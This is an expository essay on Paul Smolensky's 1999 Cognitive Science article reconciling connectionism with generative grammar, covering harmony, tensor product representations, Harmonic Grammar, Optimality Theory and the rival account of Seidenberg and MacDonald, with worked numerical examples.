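# Paul Smolensky's "Grammar-Based Connectionist Approaches to Language" (1999)

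## Neural networks and grammar before 1990

In *Grammar-based Connectionist Approaches to Language* (1999), published in the journal *Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that connectionism and generative grammar are compatible. Proponents of the two traditions had spent a decade arguing over language. His proposal was unusual because connectionists who worked on language mostly built computer models, and he suggested that they could develop formal theories of grammar instead.

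Connectionism is the study of cognition through networks of simple units. Each unit has a numerical activation and influences its neighbours through connections with numerical weights. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and sets its own activation accordingly. Pater (2018), in *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60*, gives a minimal example. One unit stands for "black" and another for "star", and they feed an output unit through weights of 0.75 and 0.34. If the output unit switches on only when its total input is above 0.5, a black diamond activates it and a white star does not. Those two weights store the network's knowledge of black things. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised a procedure that sets weights automatically, adjusting them slightly after each wrong answer. For simple networks, it finds weights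 that work if any exist. Connectionist research on language tends to start from tasks. On this view, as Alderete and Tupper (2016) describe it, knowledge of sound patterns emerges from learning to hear, recognise and produce words.

Generative grammar also goes back to 1957, when the linguist Noam Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures*. It aims to describe a speaker's implicit knowledge of a language as an explicit formal system that yields all the grammatical sentences and no others. Chomsky argued that such a system must build phrases inside phrases. An English speaker can put an "either … or" inside an "if … then", but must complete the inner pair before the outer one. A device that tracks only which word may follow which cannot enforce this order to unlimited depth.

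Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of grammar, from performance, the use of that knowledge with limited memory and attention. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although English grammar allows clauses to be nested this way. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland took such sentences as a reason to doubt that unlimited nesting is essential to human thought. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued instead that the grammar permits these sentences but memory is too limited to process them, much as a person who knows how to add can still lose track of a long sum.

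### The dispute of the 1980s

The two traditions had largely ignored each other until 1986, when Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into their past tenses. Its input units encoded the sounds of a stem such as *walk*, and its output units encoded those of the past-tense form. A single set of weights had to produce *walked*, *sang* and *went*. The network got irregular verbs right early in training, then began to produce forms like *goed*, and later got them right again, which is roughly what children do. No part of the network corresponded to a rule that adds *-ed*. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child learning the past tense has no rule to discover, and that "rule" is only a term for describing the language.

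Pinker and Prince showed in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that the model could not represent certain words, failed to master the past tense, and could learn rules that no human language has, such as reversing a word. Each unit stood for features of three neighbouring sounds, and the model kept no other record of their order. Pater explains that this coding makes turning *mad* into *dam* as easy as leaving the word alone. Some of these faults were specific to this network. David Touretzky and Deirdre Wheeler, for example, built a network in 1991 that cannot reverse words. Pater concludes that neither side won.

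Pinker and Prince also considered what a successful network would mean for symbolic theories. It might implement their rules, or it might replace the rules altogether, which they took to be Rumelhart and McClelland's view. A less drastic possibility was that it might lead theorists to new kinds of symbols and rules, suited to the operations networks perform easily. Alan Prince's later work with Smolensky fits this last description fairly well.

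The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general attack. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that thought has it as well as language. Systematicity would be expected if the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, but not if each thought is a node without parts. In that case the two thoughts would be as separate as understanding "rabbit" and understanding "tree". Connecting the nodes does not help, because a connection means only that activity in one node affects activity in another. It cannot mean that one node is part of another, or its grammatical subject.

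Fodor and Pylyshyn considered fixing this by giving the network features such as John-subject and Mary-object. This fails for longer thoughts, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates exactly the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Distinguishing the two would take about as many features as there are sentences of English. John-subject also has nothing in common with John-object except the spelling of the label, so the features don't explain systematicity. They agreed that a symbol-manipulating computer could be built out of a network, but then the symbols would explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how the brain runs them.

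### Smolensky's position in 1988

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) held that the exact account of intuitive thinking, including fluent speech, is numerical and describes units and weights. Rules and symbols describe the same system approximately, at a higher level. He wanted neither to abolish symbols nor to treat networks as mere hardware. He compared the relation between a symbolic theory and a network model to that between classical and quantum mechanics. The symbolic theory works well under some conditions, and the network model must explain which conditions and why.

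Smolensky acknowledged that this was far from established fact, and wrote that nobody yet knew whether networks had enough power for high-level cognition. By the "symbolic paradigm" he criticised, he meant computer programs offered as models of thinking, and he explicitly excluded formal theories of grammar. He argued that even if a speaker's knowledge is a huge mass of connection strengths, the science of language should still consist of stated laws as far as possible. This earlier work already contained much of the 1999 programme.

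### Harmony

If the lower level is numerical, something has to explain why behaviour at the higher level so often looks as if it followed rules. Smolensky's answer used a quantity called harmony, which measures how well a network's whole pattern of activity satisfies the constraints in its connections. Prince and Smolensky, in *Optimality* (1997), give the basic formula:

H = Σ aᵢ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two connected units, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. One multiplies the three numbers for each connected pair and adds up the results.

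A weight of −2 between two units acts as a constraint that if one unit is active, the other should not be. When both have activation +1, harmony is (+1)(−2)(+1) = −2, and the pattern violates the constraint. When one is at +1 and the other at −1, harmony is (+1)(−2)(−1) = +2, and the pattern satisfies it. A positive weight favours units that agree. The larger the weight's magnitude, the more a violation lowers harmony.

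Constraints become interesting when they conflict. Add a third unit, with a weight of +2 between units 1 and 3 and a weight of +1 between units 2 and 3. Now hold unit 1 at +1 as the input. Unit 2 should be off because of unit 1, unit 3 should be on because of unit 1, and yet units 2 and 3 should match. No pattern satisfies all three constraints. The four possible patterns have these harmonies:

| Unit 1 (input) | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Harmony |
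|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −2 + 2 + 1 = 1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 − 2 − 1 = −5 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 |

The best pattern violates the weakest constraint and satisfies the other two. Harmonic Grammar later applied weighted constraints to linguistics, and Optimality Theory replaced the weights with a ranking.

The network does not have to compute the table. Suppose it starts in the worst state, with unit 2 at +1 and unit 3 at −1. Unit 2 receives −2 from unit 1 and −1 from unit 3, a total of −3, so it switches to −1 and harmony rises from −5 to 1. Unit 3 now receives +2 from unit 1 and −1 from unit 2, a total of +1, so it switches to +1 and harmony rises to 3. Neither unit's input would now make it switch, so the network has settled.

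Harmony rises here because each connection has the same weight in both directions and the units change one at a time. Under those conditions, a unit that changes to match its total input either raises harmony or leaves it unchanged. Other networks lack this guarantee. If unit A excites unit B while B inhibits A, the two can cycle forever. A switches off because B is on, B then switches off because A is off, A switches back on because B is off, and B switches on again. Prince and Smolensky therefore restrict their claims to networks that have a harmony function.

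Even within that class, a network can get stuck on a minor peak, where no single change helps even though a better pattern exists. One remedy is to add randomness and gradually reduce it during the computation. Smolensky used this method in a small model, built with Mary Riley, that answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. For a well-posed question, the highest peak is the answer that obeys the laws of circuits, and with unlimited time the network is certain to reach it. An observer would think Ohm's law was written into the network. If time is short or the question is contradictory, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can and gives a sensible but imperfect answer.

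Smolensky used this to reinterpret competence as the set of highest peaks, which hard rules describe well, and performance as the search for them. The illustration is neat, but the circuit was tiny and Smolensky built the expertise in by hand. It also didn't show how a pattern of activity could represent a sentence.

### Tensor product representations

His solution was the tensor product representation, which he worked out between 1987 and 1990. It encodes a structure as a vector, a list of numbers that can serve as the activations of a group of units. Each symbol and each position in the structure has its own vector. To encode the structure, one multiplies every number in each symbol's vector by every number in the vector for its position, then adds the resulting vectors for all the symbols.

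Let *dogs* be (1, 2) and *bite* be (3, 1). Simply adding them gives (4, 3) in either order, so the sum cannot tell "dogs bite" from "bite dogs". Now let the first position be (1, 1) and the second position (1, −1). *Dogs* in first position becomes (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1), or (1, 1, 2, 2). The rest follows in the same way:

| Structure | Word in first position | Word in second position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
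| dogs bite | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| bite dogs | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The same two words give different vectors because each has been multiplied by a different position.

The words can also be recovered. Averaging the first two numbers and then the last two gives the word in first position. For "dogs bite" the averages are (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is *dogs*. For "bite dogs" they are 3 and 1, which is *bite*. Recovery is exact whenever the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. No unit is reserved for either position. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) makes the general point that every element of the tensor helps to encode the symbol in every position. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*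 (2026) tests whether trained networks develop such a scheme on their own.

Products can be nested, so a phrase like "big dogs" can have its own vector and then fill the subject position of a sentence. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) points out a drawback, which is that the vectors get large. The product of a two-number word vector and a two-number position vector takes four units, and a further level of nesting with two-number positions takes eight.

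This largely meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. John-subject is now the product of a vector for John and a vector for the subject position, rather than a primitive feature, and John-object uses the same John vector. A network that can represent "John loves the girl" can therefore also represent "the girl loves John". Nesting shows whether Mary is the one loved or the one hated, without requiring a new feature for every sentence.

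Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, replied that the parts of a tensor product are not real parts. Anyone who writes down "John loves the girl" also writes down "John", they argued, but a network in the state (4, −2, 3, 1) does not contain (1, 1, 2, 2). That vector exists only in the theorist's arithmetic, so it cannot cause anything. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still objected that Smolensky's vectors encode the tree structures of Classical theory, so the explanation depends on the trees.

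The complaint about causes looks weak given the worked example. A unit with connections of weight ½ from the first two units will take on the first number of whichever word comes first, and that is as causal as anything else in a network. The other half of the rejoinder is harder to answer. Systematicity is supposed to be a law about minds, but the mathematics does not require a network to use tensor products, or to use the same John vector in both positions. Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, doubted that any existing connectionist system would survive this argument if Smolensky's did not. The argument could also be applied to Classical machines, since a programmer can write a grammar that accepts one of the two sentences and rejects the other. The argument did not bring the sides together. *On being systematically connectionist*, a paper from the 1990s, reports no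 known case of a major defender of the Classical view conceding in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-Classical way.

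## Harmonic Grammar and Optimality Theory, 1990 to 1997

Tensor products represent a sentence as a pattern of activity, and in a suitable network every pattern has a harmony. In 1990 Smolensky and two colleagues at the University of Colorado, the linguist Géraldine Legendre and Yoshiro Miyata, combined these two ideas in a theory they named Harmonic Grammar. Their paper *Harmonic Grammar* (Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, 1990) proposed that the harmony of a sentence measures how acceptable speakers find it.

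### From connections to soft rules

Nobody knows the connection weights or word vectors in a speaker's brain. Legendre and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting the harmony formula in terms of symbols. A sentence's vector is the sum of the vectors for its parts, and the formula multiplies activations two at a time. The sentence's harmony is therefore the sum of one number for each part and one for each pair of parts.

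The vectors for "dogs bite" and "bite dogs" can illustrate this. Suppose the network has a single connection, with a weight of −1, between units 2 and 3. The pattern for "dogs bite" is (4, −2, 3, 1), so its harmony is (−2)(−1)(3) = 6. On its own, *dogs* in first position, (1, 1, 2, 2), contributes (1)(−1)(2) = −2. *Bite* in second position, (3, −3, 1, −1), contributes (−3)(−1)(1) = 3. The remaining 5 comes from the combination: (1)(−1)(1) + (−3)(−1)(2). The same arithmetic works for the other order:

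| Structure | First word alone | Second word alone | The pair | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs bite | −2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| bite dogs | −3 | 2 | −5 | −6 |

A linguist who had only this table could tell that "dogs bite" is better without knowing anything about the units. Legendre and colleagues treated the numbers in such a table as unknowns and estimated them from speakers' judgements. Each number is then the strength of a soft rule, the fixed amount of harmony a sentence loses when it violates the rule's condition. Other rules may make up the loss, so a sentence can violate a soft rule and still be grammatical, which a traditional rule does not allow.

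Because these rules come from a network, none can refer to three parts of a sentence at once, since the formula never multiplies three activations. As structures get longer, the number of possible sentences grows much faster than the number of pairs, so a good fit to the data becomes harder to get by luck. But Legendre and colleagues acknowledged that if the underlying network has many more adjustable quantities than the grammar has rules, any set of strengths can probably be produced by some network. In that case the network restricts only the form of the rules, and their strengths have to be set from the data.

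### The French application

In a companion paper, also titled *Harmonic Grammar*, Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky (1990) applied the method to a puzzle about French verbs that take no object. *La glace est facile à faire fondre* ("ice is easy to make melt") is acceptable, but *Les étudiants sont faciles à faire travailler* ("the students are easy to make work") is not. When a verb takes an object, only the object can come first in this construction. Many linguists concluded that "the ice" in "the ice melts" is also an object at a deeper level of structure, while "the students" in "the students work" is a true subject. They call verbs like *fondre* unaccusative.

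But a verb's class can depend on the construction used to test it. Legendre had found ten constructions that separate the two classes, and many verbs behave like *fondre* in some of them and like *travailler* in others. *Exister* ("exist") is a textbook unaccusative by meaning, but it behaves like an unaccusative in only one of the ten constructions. A standard syntactic account explained the pattern for roughly half the verbs, and the simple rules about meaning that linguists had proposed for other languages failed in French.

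Legendre and colleagues studied 143 verbs in four of the constructions. Some verbs appeared with more than one kind of noun, so there were 190 verb-noun combinations and 760 sentence types. Several French speakers, including Legendre, rated the sentences on a five-point scale from acceptable to unacceptable. The model's rules referred to the construction, to whether the noun was animate and acted deliberately, and to two properties of the verb, such as whether it describes an event with a natural end. They also referred to whether the noun was a deep subject or a deep object. The sentence doesn't show which it is, so the network computed the harmony of both options and kept the higher value.

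The model had 175 adjustable weights. Of these, 143 recorded how strongly each verb tended to take a deep subject or a deep object, and 32 were for general rules of French. A standard training procedure set the weights by repeatedly reducing the difference between the model's output and the speakers' ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best run put 2 of the 760 sentences on the wrong side of 0.5 and missed the rating by more than 0.1 on 64. The worst run put 9 on the wrong side and missed by more than 0.1 on 120. Legendre and colleagues knew of no other formal account that covered so much of the data.

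The fit is less impressive than it sounds because it was measured on the same sentences used to set the model's weights. The data also contain only about five judgements per verb, and each verb had its own weight. In a typical case, eight contributions totalled +32.5 and seven others totalled −31.0, leaving a net of 1.5, so a small change in any weight could reverse the verdict.

The general rules still limited the behaviour a verb's own weight could produce. For a verb and noun with given properties, they might allow only four of the sixteen possible patterns across the constructions. This is a testable prediction about new verbs, but the paper does not test it. Legendre and colleagues also warned against treating the training as a model of how children learn, partly because it relied on examples labelled unacceptable.

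In *Harmonic Grammars for Formal Languages*, Smolensky proved that Harmonic Grammar can define any context-free language, a class that includes languages with unlimited nesting of phrases, using soft rules about single symbols and pairs of symbols. In his construction, a correct analysis has a harmony of exactly zero and every faulty one has negative harmony. He extended the method to unrestricted grammars, which can generate any language that a computer program can.

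### Why Prince and Smolensky gave up numbers

This power is a problem for linguists who want to know why human languages resemble one another, because a theory that can describe every language a computer can generate does not, by itself, explain why people speak so few of them. The linguist Alan Prince cared a great deal about this issue, which he and Steven Pinker had raised in their 1988 criticism of the past-tense network.

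By 1990 Prince was nevertheless helping the connectionists. Legendre and colleagues thanked him for discussions and for the word "isoharmonic", which describes a network of units and a network of symbols whose matching states have the same harmony. Prince and Smolensky presented Optimality Theory in 1991 and circulated a book-length manuscript on it in 1993.

In *Optimality Theory*, Prince and Smolensky (1993) kept the idea that a grammatical form is the best compromise between conflicting constraints, but they dropped the numerical weights. They thought a critic would be right to worry that numbers permit endless trade-offs, in which several small successes on some constraints could cancel one serious failure on another, and that a theory flexible enough to describe anything would explain nothing. They answered that a grammar needs only the order of its constraints.

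In Optimality Theory, all languages share the same constraints and candidate forms and differ only in the ranking of the constraints. Under strict domination, success on lower-ranked constraints cannot make up for failure on a higher-ranked one. To find the grammatical form, one keeps the candidates that violate the top constraint least, compares those that remain on the next constraint, and continues until a single candidate is left.

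Prince and Smolensky illustrate this with sentences about the weather. One constraint requires every sentence to have a subject, and another requires every word to contribute to the meaning. English ranks the subject constraint higher, so its speakers say "it rains", with a meaningless "it". Italian has the opposite ranking, so its speakers just say *piove*, "rains".

Most early work was on sounds, where the main conflict is between markedness and faithfulness. A markedness constraint penalises complex structure. NOCODA, for example, penalises each syllable that ends in a consonant (a coda). A faithfulness constraint requires the pronounced form to match the form stored in memory. PARSE, for example, penalises each stored sound that the speaker leaves out.

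French *petit* ("small") shows the conflict in a real language. Its stored form ends in *t*. Speakers pronounce the *t* in *petit œuf* ("little egg"), where it can begin the next syllable, but drop it in *petit chien* ("little dog"), where it would have to close a syllable. Prince and Smolensky say they have simplified the analysis. French speakers do pronounce the final consonant of many other words, such as *sac*.

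### One word in two theories

Prince and Smolensky use the invented word /batak/ to show how a ranking works. Slashes mark a stored form, and dots separate syllables in its pronunciation. This report adds the second word below, /batakt/, and the weights for illustration. NOCODA has a weight of 3 and PARSE a weight of 2, and a candidate's harmony is the negative of the weighted sum of its violations. For brevity, the example omits candidates with added vowels, such as *ba.ta.ki*, which other constraints would have to exclude.

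| Stored form | Candidate | NOCODA violations | PARSE violations | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /batak/ | ba.tak | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| /batak/ | **ba.ta** | 0 | 1 | **−2** |
| /batakt/ | **ba.takt** | 1 | 0 | **−3** |
| /batakt/ | ba.tak | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| /batakt/ | ba.ta | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The weighted grammar deletes a single final consonant but keeps a final pair. Deleting the *k* of /batak/ adds a penalty of 2 and removes a penalty of 3. Deleting both final consonants of /batakt/ adds a penalty of 4 but still removes only 3, because they close the same syllable. Deleting only one of them removes no penalty.

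If NOCODA strictly dominates PARSE, *ba.tak* and *ba.takt* lose to competitors without codas. Both words become *ba.ta*, even though /batakt/ loses two sounds. With the opposite ranking, speakers pronounce both words in full. The two rankings therefore yield two languages, one without codas and one that allows them. Neither constraint favours codas, so no ranking can produce a language that requires them.

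Raising the weight of NOCODA to 5 fixes /batakt/, because *ba.takt* now scores −5 and *ba.ta* −4. But a word with three final consonants, such as /batakts/, still keeps its coda, because keeping all three scores −5 and deleting them scores −6. In general, the weight of NOCODA must exceed twice the length of the longest final cluster. English *texts* ends in four consonant sounds, so clusters of that length would need a weight above 8.

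Fixed weights can therefore imitate strict domination as long as the number of violations has a limit, but the weights grow quickly. In Prince and Smolensky's example, a form can violate each constraint at most ten times, so each weight must be more than ten times the next one down. With five constraints, the top weight must be over 10,000 times the bottom one. If there is no limit, the top constraint must be infinitely stronger, and ordinary arithmetic cannot represent the ranking. Prince and Smolensky described Optimality Theory as an extreme form of Harmonic Grammar.

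Pater (2009), in *Weighted Constraints in Generative Linguistics*, points out that weights and rankings agree on this example if every consonant in a coda counts as a separate violation. *Ba.takt* would then score −6, and the original weights of 3 and 2 would give *ba.ta* for both words. The number of closed syllables in a word makes no difference either, since avoiding each single-consonant coda takes exactly one deletion. Prince and Smolensky had offered both the number of clusters and their length as clear illustrations of strict domination, but only length separates the theories, and only if NOCODA is violated once per closed syllable. The case for rankings therefore has to rest on a survey of real languages rather than an invented word.

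Smolensky did not always hold to strict domination. From 1993 he explored local conjunction, which allows two weak constraints to overrule a stronger one when a form violates both together. *Constraint Conjunction versus Grounded Constraint Subhierarchies in Optimality Theory* describes this as an important departure from the original theory.

The move to rankings also weakened the theory's connection to networks. The 1993 manuscript has a section on why Optimality Theory "has nothing to do with connectionism", followed by one on why it "is deeply connected to connectionism". Prince and Smolensky used no network models, rejected the mainstream connectionist aim of replacing symbols with statistics, and had not considered how a network might run their grammar. They took the idea of optimisation from connectionism, and saw the theory as a test of whether optimisation could improve generative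 grammar. Strict domination came from the study of languages, and they had not derived it from networks.

### Learning a ranking

If languages differ only in their rankings, a child who already has the constraints only has to rank them. Suppose a learner ranks NOCODA above PARSE and hears an adult pronounce /batak/ as *ba.tak*. The learner's grammar gives *ba.ta*. The adult form violates NOCODA and the learner's form violates PARSE, so PARSE must outrank NOCODA in this language. The learner moves NOCODA below PARSE, which makes the adult form optimal.

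Prince and Smolensky report a proof that this kind of correction finds a correct ranking, if one exists, after at most n(n − 1) informative examples, where n is the number of constraints. An informative example is one that shows the current ranking to be wrong. Roughly speaking, the number stays small because each such example pushes at least one constraint down, and there are only so many places to fall. The number of possible rankings grows much faster:

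| Constraints | Informative examples needed, at most | Possible rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 120 |
| 10 | 90 | 3,628,800 |

In 1997 they knew of no comparable result for other general theories of how grammars differ. However, the proof assumes that the learner knows the full structure of each example. Much of that structure can't be heard, because speech does not reliably mark how words group into phrases or sounds into larger units, and languages differ in both. In the example above, the learner also had to know that the stored form was /batak/.

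Prince and Smolensky proposed that the child uses the current grammar to guess the hidden structure, uses the guess to improve the ranking, and then guesses again. Engineers had used a similar method successfully in speech recognition, and early simulations with Optimality Theory went well, but no one had proved that the method works in general. The bound also doesn't explain where the constraints come from, which was a large part of what the opponents in the 1980s had argued about.

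### How a child can say "ta" and understand "bat"

Young children understand much more than they can say. A child who pronounces "bat" as *ta* may still recognise the word when an adult says it. This looks like a problem for any theory that uses one grammar for both speaking and listening. If the child's grammar consists of rules that turn /bat/ into *ta*, running them backwards on an adult's *bat* does not produce /bat/. The child would also need more rules than an adult, since the simplifying rules are added to the rest of the grammar. In theories where grammars consist of unbreakable constraints with adjustable settings, the child seems to need different settings for speaking and listening.

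Prince and Smolensky explain the gap with a single ranking, in which markedness constraints dominate faithfulness constraints. What changes is the set of candidates. A speaker starts from a stored word and compares pronunciations. A listener starts from a pronunciation and compares stored words. Their illustration uses three of each:

| Task | Candidate | Markedness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
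| Saying /bat/ | *bat* | violated | satisfied |
| Saying /bat/ | ***ta*** | **satisfied** | **violated** |
| Saying /bat/ | *rat* | violated | violated |
| Hearing *bat* | **/bat/** | **violated** | **satisfied** |
| Hearing *bat* | /ta/ | violated | violated |
| Hearing *bat* | /rat/ | violated | violated |

When the child speaks, *ta* is the best form because it is the only candidate that satisfies the markedness constraints, even though it differs from the stored word. When the child listens, the adult has already said *bat*, so all three candidates have that pronunciation and violate markedness equally. The faithfulness constraints then select /bat/. As the child grows up, faithfulness constraints rise in the ranking and the child's speech comes closer to the adult's.

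The explanation is economical, and it supports the general idea that grammar is a matter of choosing the best candidate. It does not support rankings over weights, because a weighted grammar would subtract the same markedness penalty from all three listening candidates, and faithfulness would again determine the winner.

Adult French is a problem for the account's treatment of listening. A listener who hears *peti* in *petit chien* must recover the stored form /petit/, although /peti/ would match the sound better. Faithfulness alone therefore selects the wrong form, unless the candidates are limited to words the listener already knows. That restriction is reasonable for recognising familiar words, but it doesn't help a child who is still learning the stored forms.

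## The 1999 article and the replies in the same issue

Smolensky's article appeared in the last 1999 issue of *Cognitive Science*, a special issue on connectionist models of language. Most of the articles before it dealt with a single ability, such as recognising spoken words, forming English plurals or reading aloud (dblp, *Cognitive Science, Volume 23, 1999*). In two broader neighbouring articles, the psychologists Mark Seidenberg and Maryellen MacDonald argued for an account of language without grammar, and the computational linguist Mark Steedman assessed connectionist work on sentences from a symbolic perspective.

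In *Grammar‐based Connectionist Approaches to Language*, Smolensky stated the fundamental commitments of connectionism and of generative grammar and argued that they are compatible. He argued that combining them produces a formal theory of grammar in which some connectionist computation is central, and he gave Harmonic Grammar and Optimality Theory as examples. He called this work grammar-based research, in contrast to the more traditional model-based research, in which connectionists build and test computer models. He concluded that the two have complementary strengths and weaknesses and that connectionists should pursue both.

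The same issue has a good example of the model-based kind. Whitney Tabor and Michael Tanenhaus modelled how people read sentences like "The cop arrested by the detective was guilty". Readers first take the cop to be making the arrest, and slow down when this turns out to be wrong. They have less trouble if the sentence begins with "the crook". Steedman (1999), in *Connectionist Sentence Processing in Perspective*, found the model's fit to reading times impressive. An Optimality Theory grammar does not predict reading times, but it does predict which combinations of syllable types a language can have, which a model of English reading does not address.

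Compatibility is a modest claim, since two theories can be compatible just by being unrelated. Smolensky needed connectionist computation to play a role in the grammar itself. He and Prince had made the fullest case for this two years earlier in *Science*.

### What the network is supposed to explain

Prince and Smolensky compared grammar to thermodynamics, whose laws use concepts such as temperature and entropy without referring to molecules. Statistical mechanics explains much of thermodynamics by treating matter as a vast number of molecules that behave probabilistically. Likewise, they argued, linguists can do Optimality Theory without mentioning units or connections, but a theory of neural computation ought to explain its basic principles. Numerical optimisation in a network would give rise to a grammar that ranks discrete structures without using numbers.

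English questions illustrate these principles. The basic English order is subject, verb, object, but in "What did John see?" the object comes first because a stronger constraint puts question words at the front. In "Who saw what?" the second question word stays in its usual place because a still stronger constraint rules out "Who what saw?", an order that some other languages allow. A sentence can therefore violate a constraint and still be grammatical, provided every alternative has worse violations.

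Prince and Smolensky listed eight properties of Optimality Theory that make sense if a harmony-maximising network carries out the grammar:

| Property of the grammar | Counterpart in the network |
|---|---|
| The grammatical form is the optimal one | The network settles on the pattern with the highest harmony |
| Only forms containing the input compete | The input units stay fixed |
| Complexity comes from simple constraints interacting | Each connection links only two units |
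| Constraints are violable, and forms can satisfy them to different degrees | Other connections can outweigh any one connection |
| Constraints conflict heavily | Connections push the same unit in opposite directions |
| Relative strength settles conflicts | Larger weights affect harmony more |
| A grammar is a set of relative strengths | The network's knowledge is its set of weights |
| Learning a grammar means adjusting the strengths | Learning means changing the weights |

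They wrote that the network hypothesis "rationalizes" these properties. The word could mean that the network makes them inevitable or only unsurprising, and which meaning applies varies from row to row.

The first two rows follow directly. A network that maximises harmony while its input stays fixed will, by definition, output the best pattern that contains the input. The role of relative strength also follows, because harmony is a weighted sum.

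Maximising harmony does not imply heavy conflict between constraints. If the weights in the three-unit network from the first section are all positive (+2, +2 and +1), the pattern with all three units at +1 has harmony 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and satisfies every constraint. This network maximises harmony with no conflict to resolve. Prince and Smolensky claimed only that constraints typically conflict in a complex, densely connected network. Linguists discovered that constraints conflict in English by studying English.

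The row on simple constraints is also weaker than it looks. A connection is simple because it links two units, but many connections would have to enforce a constraint like NOCODA together, because many units jointly encode the consonant and its position in a tensor product representation. The harmony formula limits each soft rule to one or two parts of a structure, but it doesn't determine which parts matter or why a language should restrict the ends of syllables.

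All eight rows also depend on the assumption that the brain's language network has a harmony function, which many networks lack. In 1997 the evidence for this assumption was the success of the grammars, not measurements of brains, so the assumption added little independent support to the grammars.

Prince and Smolensky also proposed testing whether the hypothesis led to new results in linguistics. Their best example was the proposal that a child uses a single grammar when simplifying words in speech and when understanding them correctly. They described a hypothetical network with the stored form of *slipped*, /slip+d/, at the bottom and its pronunciation, *slipt*, at the top. The network models speaking by holding the bottom pattern fixed and filling in the top, and listening by doing the reverse with the same connections. This leads naturally to the idea that speaking and listening differ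 only in which candidates compete. The network is a real contribution, although a linguist who already thought of grammar as optimisation could have reached the same idea without it.

They also named two features of Optimality Theory that principles of neural computation did not explain: strict domination and the universality of constraints. These gaps, which they called "stimulating challenges", are serious because the two features distinguish Optimality Theory from the Harmonic Grammar of 1990. The eight properties in the table fit Harmonic Grammar just as well. The argument from networks therefore supports the general idea that grammar is optimisation, but gives no reason to prefer rankings to weights.

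The comparison with thermodynamics fails at the same point. Physicists can derive the steady pressure of a gas from molecular collisions because the irregularities of individual collisions average out over a large enough number. Prince and Smolensky had no comparable derivation showing how numerical weights turn into a strict ranking as a network grows. They described Optimality Theory as "exactly neural network optimization, specialized to the case of strict domination", but the specialisation still needed explaining. This objection does not refute the 1999 claim of compatibility, which requires only that a grammar contain some connectionist computation.

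### Seidenberg and MacDonald's account without grammar

Other connectionists drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar networks. In *Language Acquisition and Use*, printed immediately before Prince and Smolensky's article in *Science*, Seidenberg (1997) cited Optimality Theory as an alternative that still shared Chomsky's assumptions about what language is and what linguists should explain. He allowed that a grammar could describe a network's behaviour at a higher level, but only approximately, because it leaves out details of how the network works. He also acknowledged that his approach was new and had few solid results.

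*A Probabilistic Constraints Approach to Language Acquisition and Processing* (Seidenberg and MacDonald, 1999) develops this position in the special issue. It does not cite Smolensky's article, so it is a rival programme rather than a reply. Seidenberg and MacDonald deny that knowing a language is knowing a grammar. In their view, a child learns to understand and produce speech, and the resulting knowledge is roughly a network that converts between forms and meanings. They treat syntax as a pattern that develops inside the network as it learns these tasks.

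Seidenberg and MacDonald compared learning a language to learning to read. Even young readers can tell that *book* is a word and *nust* is not, and psychologists often use such judgements in experiments, but nobody would describe learning to read as learning to make them. The two argued that judgements of grammaticality are likewise a by-product of learning a language, and that linguists had mistaken them for what children learn.

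Their main illustration was a network built by Joseph Allen and Seidenberg. Its tasks were to compute meanings from a sequence of words (comprehension) and to compute the words from their meanings (production). Allen and Seidenberg trained it on ten types of sentence, with ten examples of each and a vocabulary of 97 words. It then handled new sentences of the same types, made from the same words, quite accurately.

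They also tested the network on pairs of new sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "He came to my house at noon" and the same sentence without the "to". The network computed word meanings less accurately for the ungrammatical sentences, although nobody had labelled any sentence ungrammatical during training. Each adjustment of the weights towards the training sentences also counted against patterns that never appeared in them. Seidenberg and MacDonald used this result to challenge the argument that children must have inborn grammatical knowledge because adults don't reliably tell them which sentences are impossible.

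A harder test used sentences comparable to Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." Chomsky had argued that grammar does not depend on the probability of word sequences, because this sentence is grammatical even though its words hardly ever occur together. The network treated such sentences more like grammatical ones than ungrammatical ones. Their words formed an unlikely sequence, but the kinds of meaning followed a familiar order: two properties, a thing, an action and a manner. "Ideas colorless sleep furiously green" has no such familiar order. The result shows that a statistical learner can learn more than which word follows which.

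This is still a small result, because the network was trained on 100 sentences and tested on familiar words in familiar patterns. Seidenberg and MacDonald acknowledged that it covered very little English grammar. A defender of Smolensky could add that the result doesn't show grammar to be unnecessary. Seidenberg and MacDonald wrote that the network's weights were not a grammar because they did not take the form of rewriting rules or constraints on tree structures. But on Smolensky's view, a grammar need only describe accurately what the weights do as a whole, as temperature describes a collection of molecules, so nobody should expect to find the grammar written in the weights themselves.

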